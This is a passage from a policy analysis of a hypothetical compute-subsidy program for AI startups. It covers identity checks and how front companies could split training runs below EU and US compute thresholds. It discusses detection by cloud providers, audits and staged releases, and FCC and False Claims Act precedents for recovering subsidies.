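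KYC can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that compute providers would spend far less because only a few customers would pass the threshold. A newcomer quota undermines that argument because it requires checks on customers well below the threshold. If a full check cost $5,000, which is a guess, checking 50 recipients would still cost only $250,000, or about 0.2% of the quota's value. But the same check would equal 9% of the value of a 20,000-hour award, so small awards should get only the automated parts, mainly the sanctions screening and the search for links between applicants.

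Cost also matters for small providers, which may have no compliance staff. The American draft encouraged providers to form a consortium that would share tools and expertise with smaller members. A compute program could offer similar help by paying for one screening service that all its providers use.

The most serious objection to these checks, in a program meant to help newcomers, is that they may exclude honest applicants. Egan and Heim list a director or senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern as a possible risk factor. Many AI researchers have worked in more than one country, and a founder who keeps a visiting post at a Chinese university could be flagged even if the company has no other tie to China. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the flag would trigger a report to the government, which might frighten off an honest founder even if nothing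 came of it. The issue is becoming more sensitive in banking too, where WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes proposed changes that concern owners' immigration status and how often banks collect ownership information.

A program can reduce this harm by treating such ties as a reason to ask questions, and by rejecting an applicant only for a confirmed legal restriction or a failure to show who controls the company. The American draft usefully required providers to have one procedure for giving hard-to-verify customers limited access while checks continued, and another for redress if the provider could not confirm who the customer was. The suggested early release of 20,000 hours to likely winners would be a form of limited access. However, the sanctions check has to come first, because giving even $55,000 of compute to the wrong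 company may be illegal.

Sanctions lists contain common names, so some applications will be delayed because a startup's founder shares a name with a listed person. The provider should have a deadline, such as ten working days, to compare the founder's date of birth and passport with the listed person's. If the provider still can't decide, the agency should decide and give the startup a chance to reply. Otherwise, a provider that wants to avoid all risk can leave the application open until the startup gives up.

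## Adding up training compute across separate companies

A provider that verifies every customer can still miss a very large training run split among several of them. The legal duties depend on the size of the whole run, so somebody has to add up the parts.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The company that releases such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These rules became enforceable in August 2026, on the schedule that Bertuzzi (2026) described in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act but not these rules, according to the National Law Review.

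California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

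| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What counts | All training of the model, including later development by the company or on its behalf | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Same as California |
| Who has the duties | The company that releases the model under its own name, even if others developed it | A "person" who used, or intends to use, that much compute | Same, but a "person" can be a group acting in concert |
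| Role of affiliates | Their work counts if they do it on the company's behalf | Their revenue counts toward a $500 million line for heavier duties | Same as California |

According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers who meet only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. A small front company controlled by a large developer would have to add its parent's revenue to its own, so it could not claim the lighter duties.

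### Splitting a run hides the total but does not lower it

Suppose eight front entities each win a full award in the running example and use it on the same model. Each contributes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this is one model from the start of its main training run, including any work that others do on behalf of the company releasing it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

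The company must estimate the total training compute before the main run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. If it doesn't, the Commission can classify the model without a notification and fine the company. So the eight fronts gain a legal advantage only if nobody finds out that they are working together.

The American laws leave more room for argument. Suppose five companies share a controller, and each uses 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train the same model. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold in both New York and California, but no single company's share does. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the State Senate, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which covers the five companies together. California's list of definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack,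 has no entry for "person". A California court might well decide that the controller used all the compute through its companies, but that argument would be unnecessary in New York.

New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's research institutions, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI. A company doesn't become exempt just by working with a professor, but the exemption gives a controller a reason to describe commercial training as university research.

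A law that added up all the compute spent on a model would catch many honest startups, because startups often begin by adapting a free model that someone else trained. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the training compute of one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold, so a startup adapting the model would exceed the threshold before doing any training of its own. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the same kind of duties as the original developer only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A startup modifying Llama 3.1-405B would need nine full awards to pass that limit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not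 frontier developers.

This protection is reasonable, but it could also protect a front company. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B continues the training with 2.5 × 10^24. If the two are independent, B is below the one-third limit and A is below the threshold, so neither has to notify anyone. If A controls B, the work was almost certainly done on A's behalf, and the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. The legal result depends on who controls B, which can't be determined by counting chip-hours.

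### A method for finding split runs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers to find such runs. It considers three kinds of compute structuring: dividing a run into stages, spreading it over several accounts at the same time, and disguising training as another kind of work.

The method uses measurements that providers mostly already have. Besides the chip-hours they bill for, providers can record how fast the machines exchange data with one another, how much data enters and leaves the cluster, and how much power the cluster draws.

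The first algorithm sorts jobs. The provider asks the customer whether a job is training and accepts a yes. If the customer says no, the provider compares the job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job that reaches all three limits is "training", a job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening level of 10^24, so that the provider notices pieces of a larger run. They argue that disguising a job doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

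The second algorithm takes one customer's identity and examines all of that customer's flagged jobs. For every possible stretch of time, it does the following:

1. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

A customer needs an inspection if its total training compute reaches the legal threshold, or if its average speed would be enough to reach that threshold in three or four years.

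Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest runs, and that these providers can record the measurements, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. They also assume that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months, which is the reason for the speed limit. The method does not try to stop a run that takes three years or more, because by then the rest of the field should have moved far ahead.

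They also admit that the method would fail if companies could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be too little data exchange to notice. They consider such training unproven for the largest models.

The paper's conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" follows from its assumptions. Seferis and Fist did not test the algorithms on real customers, so nobody knows how many split runs the algorithms would find or how many honest customers they would flag. Hidden training is a particular worry because, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out, the whole defense fails if customers can hide training from the provider that hosts them.

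Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular pattern that training produces in a data center's power use. They report encouraging results from simulated data centers, where they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried in these simulations hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also forced the operator to use 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

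A compute program has less use for this, since most recipients say openly that they are training models. It needs to know whether two recipients are training the same model.

### The method checks one customer at a time

If a provider runs the second algorithm on eight front entities, it treats them as eight separate customers and gets a total of 1.4 × 10^24 for each, which gives it no reason to inspect any of them. The algorithm can't detect that one party is acting as several customers. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing this, and they expect providers to have some fraud checks of this kind already.

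One remedy is to group the customers by owner before running the algorithm. If an agency has established that one party controls all eight, the provider can treat them as one customer, and the method works as designed. The method then depends entirely on the ownership checks. If the controller deceived the agency when applying, the algorithm will still treat the eight as separate customers.

The other remedy is to compare customers with each other. This could work for jobs that run at the same time even if nobody knows who owns the companies, because heavy data exchange between two supposedly unrelated startups is itself suspicious. A program with 50 recipients has only 1,225 pairs to compare. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) consider detection relatively straightforward within one provider. Detection across several providers would require a secure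 way for them to exchange customer data without exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law.

Jobs that run one after another are harder to connect. The algorithm adds these up solely because they belong to the same customer. Without that restriction, it would also add up jobs from unrelated companies. Any eight full awards together exceed 10^25 FLOP, and there are more than 500 million ways to choose eight recipients out of 50. To connect two stages of a run, an official needs evidence that the later stage started from the weights the earlier one produced.

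### False alarms in the running example

A full award of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP is above the suggested screening level, so a provider would flag all 50 recipients. If eight of them were fronts for one controller, the other 42 flags (84%) would fall on honest startups.

Smaller awards could also count as reaching 10^24 operations. At 40% of the chip's rated speed, a recipient reaches that total after about 700,000 GPU-hours. But Seferis and Fist's first algorithm uses a job's theoretical number of operations. If a provider calculates that number at the full rated speed, the recipient reaches 10^24 after about 280,000 GPU-hours, less than the average British request of 335,000.

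Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford such large runs. A newcomer quota is meant to increase that number by paying for fairly large runs at dozens of companies that could not otherwise have afforded them. Among these companies, a 10^24 flag shows little more than that a startup used its award. The flag is still a useful trigger for paperwork, such as a declaration about the model, but it does not give inspectors a good reason to visit.

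The second algorithm should raise fewer alarms because it uses the legal threshold itself. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs about 2,700 H100s. Keeping that many busy would take 24 full awards, at 114 H100s each. An honest startup would compute at that rate only if it used its million GPU-hours within about 16 days.

But for the European threshold, the speed limit would be ten times lower, at about 270 H100s. A startup that used its award within five months would exceed that limit, even though its total compute would be only a seventh of the threshold. Many honest startups would want to work that fast. A compute program should therefore drop the speed test and rely on totals, since it already knows how many hours each recipient can use.

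### What makes detection harder

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data. Kryś and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this makes it significantly easier to split a run among providers, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

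Seferis and Fist gave these methods little weight because the experiments they knew of involved models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on four servers. That reason is weaker now, because Rahman describes a run with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest published so far. Its compute is about a third of a full award and a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman's simulations suggest that training on scattered chips could exceed every threshold now in law, at a considerably higher cost than in one data center. The simulations extrapolate a long way from small experiments, and Rahman says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

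Seferis and Fist expect the data exchanges in such a run to stay large and regular enough to notice, but Rahman rates the monitoring of internet traffic as nearly useless. Part of the difference is who does the monitoring. Rahman imagines internet companies searching for secret sites among ordinary homes and offices, while a cloud provider can see how much data each of its own customers sends. The provider is much better placed to notice the exchanges, though they are getting smaller.

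A subsidy program can set conditions for the chips it pays for and stop paying if a recipient refuses them. This gives less force to Mueller's argument, discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that AI compute is just distributed computing, so regulating it would require unrealistic control over all such computing. The argument is a serious objection to a worldwide system for finding every large training run.

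Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Seferis and Fist cite estimates of a threefold improvement each year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, which eight awards would cover instead of 71. If a program kept its awards the same size, each award could therefore be used to train a more capable model every year.

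Some also want the thresholds raised. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the current one catches too many older models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would make structuring through a small subsidy program much less of a concern under EU law, though the models would be no less capable.

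Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can also make a declared total misleading. A large developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on its own model and then use a front's award to distill it. The front's recorded compute would be modest. Erben and colleagues offer rules for attributing compute in such cases, but warn that every definition gives developers a reason to build something that complies on paper. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version of the law that directly covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause. A full award in the running example is worth $2.74 million, so even the earlier version would not have covered a model distilled with one award.

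A developer may own its chips. Seferis and Fist's method covers rented chips, and a compute program has information only about the chips it pays for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, which is feasible because there are still relatively few such clusters. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so European officials would need help from other governments.

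### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers all of these gaps. The table lists five that a government could use.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | Main weakness | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared register of awards | One controller with awards from several programs | Hidden owners; compute from other sources | Now |
| Declaration for each model | Total compute, starting weights, other contributors | Recipient can lie | Now |
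| Reporting by providers | Hours used, data exchanged between recipients | Privately owned chips; runs with little data exchange | Now for subsidized chips; other customers would need a law |
| Hardware attestation | What the chips ran | Most existing chips can't do it | Years away |
| Rules based on the company | Large developers, however they divide their runs | Small companies; hidden affiliates | Needs new law |

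A register of awards would take little work to keep, since most programs have only dozens or hundreds of recipients. Each entry would list the company, its parents, the people who control it, the hours and the dates. Without a register, the compute held by a controller with three full awards in each of three countries would look modest to every agency, but would total almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Each recipient would declare which weights it is starting from, how much compute has already gone into them, how much more it expects to use from any source, and who will receive the resulting model. A startup anywhere near a threshold needs most of this information anyway. Officials could not detect a false answer from the declaration alone, but they could compare it with other evidence.

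Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates of total training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. The other multiplies the number of model parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and by six. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a factor of more than ten as a sign that something is wrong.

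That standard is too loose for a compute program. Suppose a startup declares only its one award, 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The second estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold but only about 8.4 times the declared amount. A program should ask questions about any gap larger than about a factor of three.

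Erben and colleagues also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such a model could come from a front, but it could just as easily come from a startup with a better training method, which is the kind of newcomer a program most hopes to find. Officials should treat a surprisingly good model as a reason to ask how the company made it.

It is easier to get providers to report within a subsidy program than across the whole market. The agency can require providers to report as a condition of joining, and recipients can consent when they accept an award. If every provider reports to the agency, competing cloud companies don't have to share customer lists with each other, which removes much of the antitrust problem. Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team investigate companies directly and make spot checks, which would be manageable with 50 recipients.

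With hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its work that its operator can't alter. In principle, such records could show that one company's training began with weights from another company's run, even if the two had no visible connection. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that manufacturers would need two to four years to build the technology into their products. Rahman notes that many chips already in use can't be upgraded, and a controller could keep using those for years.

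Rahman also compares other countermeasures and considers whistleblower programs and a register of chips with verified locations the most effective against private companies. A scattered operation needs more people and sites than a single data center, so more people could report it. The same is true of a controller with many front entities, each of which needs directors and probably engineers who can answer an interviewer's questions.

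#### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could also apply to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of how much compute any one model used. H.R. 9925, a bill in the US House of Representatives, for example, partly takes this approach. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but would define a large developer by its AI spending. According to PolicyRisk, the company and its affiliates would need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months and to have more than $50 million in revenue.

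A company-based rule takes away much of the benefit of splitting a run. A developer that already spends billions has the same duties whether it trains one model of 10^26 FLOP or ten of 10^25. Officials would not have to decide which work belongs to which model, which distillation and constant updates make harder every year.

The rule has two weaknesses for a compute program. A small company may train a dangerous model without spending much, especially as algorithms improve, and free compute might not count as spending at all. The whole imaginary quota is worth about $411 million over three years, so a controller that captured all of it would still be well below $1 billion unless it had other spending. A law of this kind should count subsidized hours at their market price.

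A company-based rule would also still depend on finding affiliates. If a large developer hides its control of a startup, the startup would still look like a small company. But the parent already has duties for its own work, so it has less to gain from hiding one more run. Company-based rules would work best alongside the model thresholds, which can still cover a small company with an unusually large model.

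### What one program could carry

The imaginary program has enough compute for a complete training run at the European threshold. The table shows how many recipients a controller would need if each received a million GPU-hours a year and the chips worked as efficiently as they would in a single cluster.

| Length of the run | Recipients needed for 10^25 FLOP | Recipients needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
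| 1 year | 8 | 71, more than the program has |
| 18 months | 5 | 47 |
| 3 years | 3 | 24 |

A training run of 10^26 operations is not a realistic danger from this program alone. A controller would need 47 of the 50 places to finish within 18 months, the longest run that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to accept. Even a three-year run would need 24 places. If the program caught one false applicant in five and each discovery exposed the rest, all 24 would survive the first check about once in 200 attempts.

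Three fronts that each won an award three years in a row would have enough compute to reach the European threshold, and all three would pass the first round of checks about half the time. If the program checked them again as thoroughly before each renewal, their chance of passing every round would fall to 13%. Splitting the work among separate clusters would also waste some of the compute. If it wasted half, a one-year run would need 15 recipients instead of eight.

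But a developer that mainly wants to avoid the law would find it easier to rent the chips through several ordinary customer accounts than to win eight competitive awards. The seven million GPU-hours in a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $19 million at the October price, which a large developer can afford.

A subsidy is more likely to supply the last part of a training run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on its own chips and stops just short of the European threshold. One front company with one full award could continue the training and push the total over the threshold, to 1.04 × 10^25. Officials would see a single startup using its hours as promised, and neither the register of awards nor a comparison between recipients would show anything unusual. They would be most likely to notice if they used the declaration to ask where the starting weights came from and checked the answer.

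## Monitoring use, recovering subsidies and punishing fraud

A startup's declaration can become false within months of signing if the startup sells its remaining compute hours, gives its investor the trained model or accepts a takeover. The award agreement should therefore ban the resale or transfer of hours, treat an exclusive license to the model as a transfer, and require prompt notice of any new owner or large lender. The program also has to check how recipients use their hours, or dishonest ones will ignore these terms.

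### What usage logs can show

Officials can check usage logs for departures from a customer's proposal without seeing its code or data. Suppose a twelve-person startup wins a million GPU-hours to train a model on 128 chips for about eleven months, but the log shows 1,024 chips running from the first day and finishing in 41 days. Most teams begin with small test runs, some of which crash. A full-size run with no earlier tests in the log may mean that another company developed the software. The startup may instead have tested it on its own machines, so officials should ask for those results.

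| Record | What officials can compare it with | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours used by each job | Size and schedule in the proposal | The team changed its plan after early results |
| Small tests and failed jobs | The team's account of how it developed the model | Tests on other machines |
| Data leaving the cluster | Where the startup said it would keep the model | A backup |
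| Login names, places and times | The named technical staff | Remote work or a declared contractor |

Officials can estimate a model's size and check whether the volume of outgoing data matches it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If about that much data goes to a large developer's network on the day training ends, officials should ask what the data was.

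Random audits can reveal some things that logs don't show. An auditor could ask a startup's engineers to load a saved copy of their half-trained model and resume training for an hour, then check whether the results roughly match those recorded the first time. A startup that lent its computing hours to someone else may have no copy to load. The auditor only needs to watch and doesn't have to take away any code or data.

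If a program audited 10 of its 50 recipients at random each year, each would have a one-in-five chance of being audited. If auditors exposed 80% of the fronts they examined, the audits would catch only 16% of all fronts in the program each year. Catching a third would require 21 audits a year.

### Releasing hours in stages

In the running example, suppose the program can't recover anything from a front company once the hours are gone. If the program checks once, with a one-in-five chance of catching the front, and then releases all one million hours, the controller gains $1.89 million on average after paying $300,000 to set up the company. If the program releases the hours in four parts and checks before each one, the average gain falls to $1.32 million. With twelve monthly parts, it falls to about $550,000.

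These figures assume that each check has an independent one-in-five chance of success. Checking the same list of shareholders twelve times would reveal very little, so later checks should use the logs and payment records accumulated since the previous check.

Releasing the hours in equal monthly parts would also make large training runs impossible, because a run may need a thousand chips at once. The program could instead release 100,000 hours for tests, review the logs within a week, and then let the startup use the rest as fast as its run requires. This would put $274,000 at risk before the review instead of $2.74 million, but the program would lose the later checks.

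### The FCC's unjust-enrichment rule

The FCC also places conditions on small bidders after they win. Under its unjust-enrichment rule, a company that bought a license at a discount must repay some or all of the discount if it sells the license to an ineligible company or no longer qualifies for the discount. For example, a company that got $25 million off a license and soon sold it to a national carrier could owe the whole $25 million.

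The FCC has changed the repayment period several times. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, one 1995 rule required full repayment throughout a license's ten-year term. A 1997 rule required full repayment for the first five years and a declining share after that. By early 2006, the duty to repay ended after five years.

The FCC had by then learned that some small bidders had agreed to lease their spectrum to companies that could not get the discount. Council Tree, the investment firm that later challenged the cap on credits, proposed stricter rules. In February 2006 the FCC asked for comments on how to stop companies from getting around its eligibility rules, and in April it adopted three measures:

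- If a small company leased or resold more than 25% of its capacity to one customer, the FCC would add that customer's revenue to the company's own.
- If it leased or resold more than 50% to all customers together, it would lose its eligibility.
- The repayment period would return to ten years.

The 50% limit covered a gap in the 25% rule. A company could lease 20% to each of three carriers without triggering the 25% rule, leaving only 40% for its own business.

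Council Tree then sued over the new rules. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it. In August 2010 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FCC had not done this properly for the 50% limit and the ten-year period. It vacated both but left the 25% rule in place. The court did not say that the vacated rules were unreasonable, and the FCC could have proposed them again.

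By the time the court ruled, the FCC had sold about $33 billion of licenses in two large auctions under the new rules. The court left the results in place, partly because Council Tree had caused a delay by suing too early. Small businesses made up more than half the winners in both auctions, so the stricter rules had not deterred them. But in the 2006 auction they accounted for only $551 million of nearly $14 billion.

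Five weeks after the ruling, Leap, whose carrier subsidiary had financed Denali, applied to take control of it, and completed the purchase in December 2010. The shorter repayment period may have made the purchase cheaper, though the timing could be a coincidence.

A compute program should publish its draft resale limits and repayment terms for comment before the first application round. Otherwise, a court might cancel the terms after recipients have used their hours. Stricter resale limits are also easier to justify for compute than for spectrum, because a startup can return subsidized hours it doesn't need, while a phone company may have good reason to lease out spare capacity for years.

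### A front that waits

A controller can also wait for the repayment period to end. U.S. Cellular, then the fifth-largest American mobile carrier, allegedly planned to do this through Advantage Spectrum, the small bidder that FCC staff approved after the DISH decision. Advantage won 124 licenses in the same auction as DISH's partners and received nearly $113 million in credits.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *O'Connor v. US Cellular Corporation* (2026) sets out the allegations of Mark O'Connor and Sara Leibman, who brought the suit. William Vail, a retiree in Florida, registered Advantage in 2014. U.S. Cellular owned 90% and paid for the licenses. The FCC issued them in July 2016, so the duty to repay ended five years later, in July 2021, a year before Advantage had to serve 40% of the population in its areas. O'Connor and Leibman say that Vail had secretly agreed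 to hand over the company after those five years. In 2025 the FCC approved the transfer of control to U.S. Cellular.

O'Connor and Leibman visited Advantage's office during the auction and found it vacant. They say the bidding took place at another company's offices, and that Advantage's later addresses included a strip mall and a home in a retirement community. In *United States v. U.S. Cellular Corporation*, Katsas (2025) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Advantage had not even established "a convincing façade". The judges found a secret agreement plausible because the company's behavior otherwise made little sense. Nobody has proved the allegations, but in August 2026 a judge let the suit go ahead.

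A controller that waits would lose more in AI than in other fields. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, anyone could match a two-year-old model with a ninth of its training compute. But an investor that copies the weights on the day training ends doesn't have to wait or buy the startup, so the duty to repay should also apply when an ineligible party gets the model.

A two-year repayment period would probably be long enough. Many honest startups hope that a larger company will buy them, and a buyer paying $60 million could repay a $2.74 million award without abandoning the deal. If a startup concealed an agreement, the two years should begin only when officials learn of it.

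### What a program can take back

Unused hours are the easiest part of a subsidy to recover, because the provider only has to close the account. If officials find a front company halfway through its award, they save $1.37 million of compute. But the program also loses any hour in which a chip sits idle, so a short reserve list of approved startups ready to use the compute would help.

Money is harder to recover because the front may have spent its cash on salaries or sent it back to the controller. A program that reimburses bills, as Canada's does, is in a better position because the front has to pay the provider first. The program could hold back the last fifth of the subsidy until an audit. Honest startups would have to wait for that money too, so the audit needs a deadline.

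The award agreement could also let the program take ownership of the model, license it to other newcomers or publish its weights if the recipient commits fraud. None of these remedies would delete any copy the controller kept. Publication would end the controller's exclusive use, but it would be irresponsible if the model were dangerous, and unfair to an innocent partner whose data went into it. Ownership would have limited value after a long dispute, because the model would be out of date.

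### Treble damages and the one-in-three rule

The False Claims Act, passed in 1863 to stop fraud by Civil War contractors, is the main American law for recovering money obtained from the government by fraud. A company that knowingly makes a false claim owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower who sues under the Act can receive up to 30% of the proceeds. The government may take over the case, leave it to the whistleblower or ask the court to dismiss it.

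The law firm Steptoe reports that the government won a record $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, including $5.3 billion from cases that whistleblowers started. More than $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the Act works against front companies in smaller subsidy programs.

Paying three times the gain amounts to repayment plus a fine of twice the gain. If a false identity costs nothing, and there are no other penalties, cheating stops being profitable when

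(1 − p)s − 2ps = 0,

so p = 1/3. The program has to catch at least one fraud in three. With the $300,000 front in the running example, the required rate is 30%, compared with 65% under a $1 million fine. If the program catches only one in five, a front still gains about $800,000 on average. To deter it, the total payment would have to be about 4.5 times the subsidy.

Settlements are often smaller than treble damages. According to the Department of Justice, DISH Wireless agreed to pay over $17 million to settle claims, including that it enrolled more than 2,400 subscribers using duplicate beneficiaries. EchoStar, DISH's owner, said the administrator of the internet subsidies had sought $13.9 million. If that was all DISH Wireless gained, the settlement was about 1.2 times its gain. At that multiple, a program would have to catch roughly four frauds in five to make fraud unprofitable on average.

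The Act also fits some compute programs better than others. A false request for reimbursement is a claim for money, but a false request for free hours on a public computer is less clearly one. An agency should therefore state the dollar value of the hours in the award agreement. Programs outside the United States would need a similar law or a contract that sets the penalty.

### Vermont National's suit against DISH

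Vermont National Telephone, whose subsidiary had bid in the same auction as Northstar and SNR, sued DISH and the two companies in May 2015, alleging that they had concealed agreements that gave DISH control of Northstar and SNR. It sought about $10 billion for the government, three times the $3.3 billion in credits that the two companies had claimed.

The Justice Department declined to take over the case. The court then put it on hold while DISH's partners appealed the FCC's decision. A judge dismissed it in March 2021, and the D.C. Circuit revived it in May 2022. In November 2023, a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Vermont National Telephone Company v. Northstar Wireless, LLC et al*. By January 2024, Vermont National had collected thousands of documents and taken testimony from 25 witnesses.

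In March 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to end the case. The department's *United States' Response to Relator's Objections* (2025) cites weak evidence of concealment, the lack of apparent damages and the burden on federal agencies of answering requests for documents and testimony. The FCC had accepted that Northstar and SNR disclosed their agreements, and it had denied the credits, so the government never lost the $3.3 billion.

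Vermont National's lawyers called the idea that the FCC suffered no damage "nonsensical on its face". Communications Daily's *DOJ Will Seek Dismissal of AWS-3 Fraud Suit Against Dish* quotes their warning that bidders could commit fraud "with impunity" as long as the fraud failed. The lawyers also suggested that the Justice Department was protecting a political donor, since DISH's political action committee had given more than $5 million to Democratic causes. That suspicion looks weaker now, because the Trump administration reviewed the case in 2025 and also asked the court to dismiss it.

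The lawyers' warning about failed fraud is stronger, and it applies to compute. If a program catches a front before releasing any compute hours, it has lost little, so a penalty of three times its loss is also small. The controller loses only the $300,000 it spent on the front. Without another penalty, the program would have to catch 89% of fronts to make cheating unprofitable. A program therefore needs a fixed fine for knowingly false applications, whether or not they succeed.

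In April 2025 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the case. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the government needs only a reasonable argument for dismissing such a case, namely that its burdens outweigh its benefits. The magistrate also recommended denying Vermont National's request for about $129 million, its proposed share of what DISH's companies had paid for defaulting on some licenses. Vermont National had earlier argued that these payments were not a penalty for fraud.

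EchoStar's annual report for 2025 lists the case as still awaiting the district judge's decision, and no final ruling is publicly known. Vermont National filed the suit more than eleven years ago. If a controller's money earns 10% a year, repaying three times the subsidy after eleven years, without interest, costs the controller about as much as returning the subsidy immediately. A delay this long removes nearly all of the deterrent, even when the government wins.

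### Why competitors and insiders find fronts

A competitor knows the industry and has a reason to look for fraud. It may wonder how an unknown company could afford to outbid it, or recognize a rival's employee at the supposed startup. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Network Denied Rehearing in FCC License Auction Fraud Case* (2022) reported that Vermont National says DISH's scheme kept it from competing fairly. Leibman, one of the two people suing U.S. Cellular, is a former FCC attorney, according to Broadband Breakfast's *D.C. Circuit Says Whistleblower Suit Against UScellular Can Continue* (2025). Insiders can know even more, including what a controller said but never wrote down.

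Treble damages on a full compute award come to $8.2 million, so a 30% reward would be almost $2.5 million. An engineer might well report an employer for that amount, but would get nothing if the employer is a shell company with no assets. A program could offer a smaller reward that doesn't depend on collecting damages, such as 10% of the value of the compute hours it cancels because of a tip.

Agencies do not always welcome such help. The FCC found no reason to question U.S. Cellular's qualifications when O'Connor and Leibman brought it their allegations. The FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed a petition from Vermont National's subsidiary about DISH's construction deadlines because the subsidiary lacked standing (a sufficient stake in the matter).

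Competitors can also abuse the process. A large developer could file a weak complaint to scare investors away from a promising startup, and a company with twelve employees could hardly survive a case with 25 depositions. American law offers some protection by requiring whistleblowers to describe the fraud in detail and allowing the government to ask the court to dismiss the case. Courts also reject suits that mostly repeat public information, unless the whistleblower adds something important. O'Connor and Leibman lost a related suit in February 2025 because it relied on an earlier case, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cellular Defeats Bids to Revive Spectrum License Fraud Suit* (2025).

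For a small program, confidential complaints would be safer than lawsuits as a first step. Officials could compare a complaint with the logs, contracts and bank records they already hold, and contact the startup only if something didn't match. They could also fine anyone who knowingly made a false complaint.

American whistleblower suits face constitutional challenges. In September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned a ruling that such suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. It sent two other constitutional arguments back to the lower court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes similar challenges in two more appeals courts. If the program paid rewards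 under its own rules, those rewards would not depend on how these cases are decided.

### Punishing a company with no money

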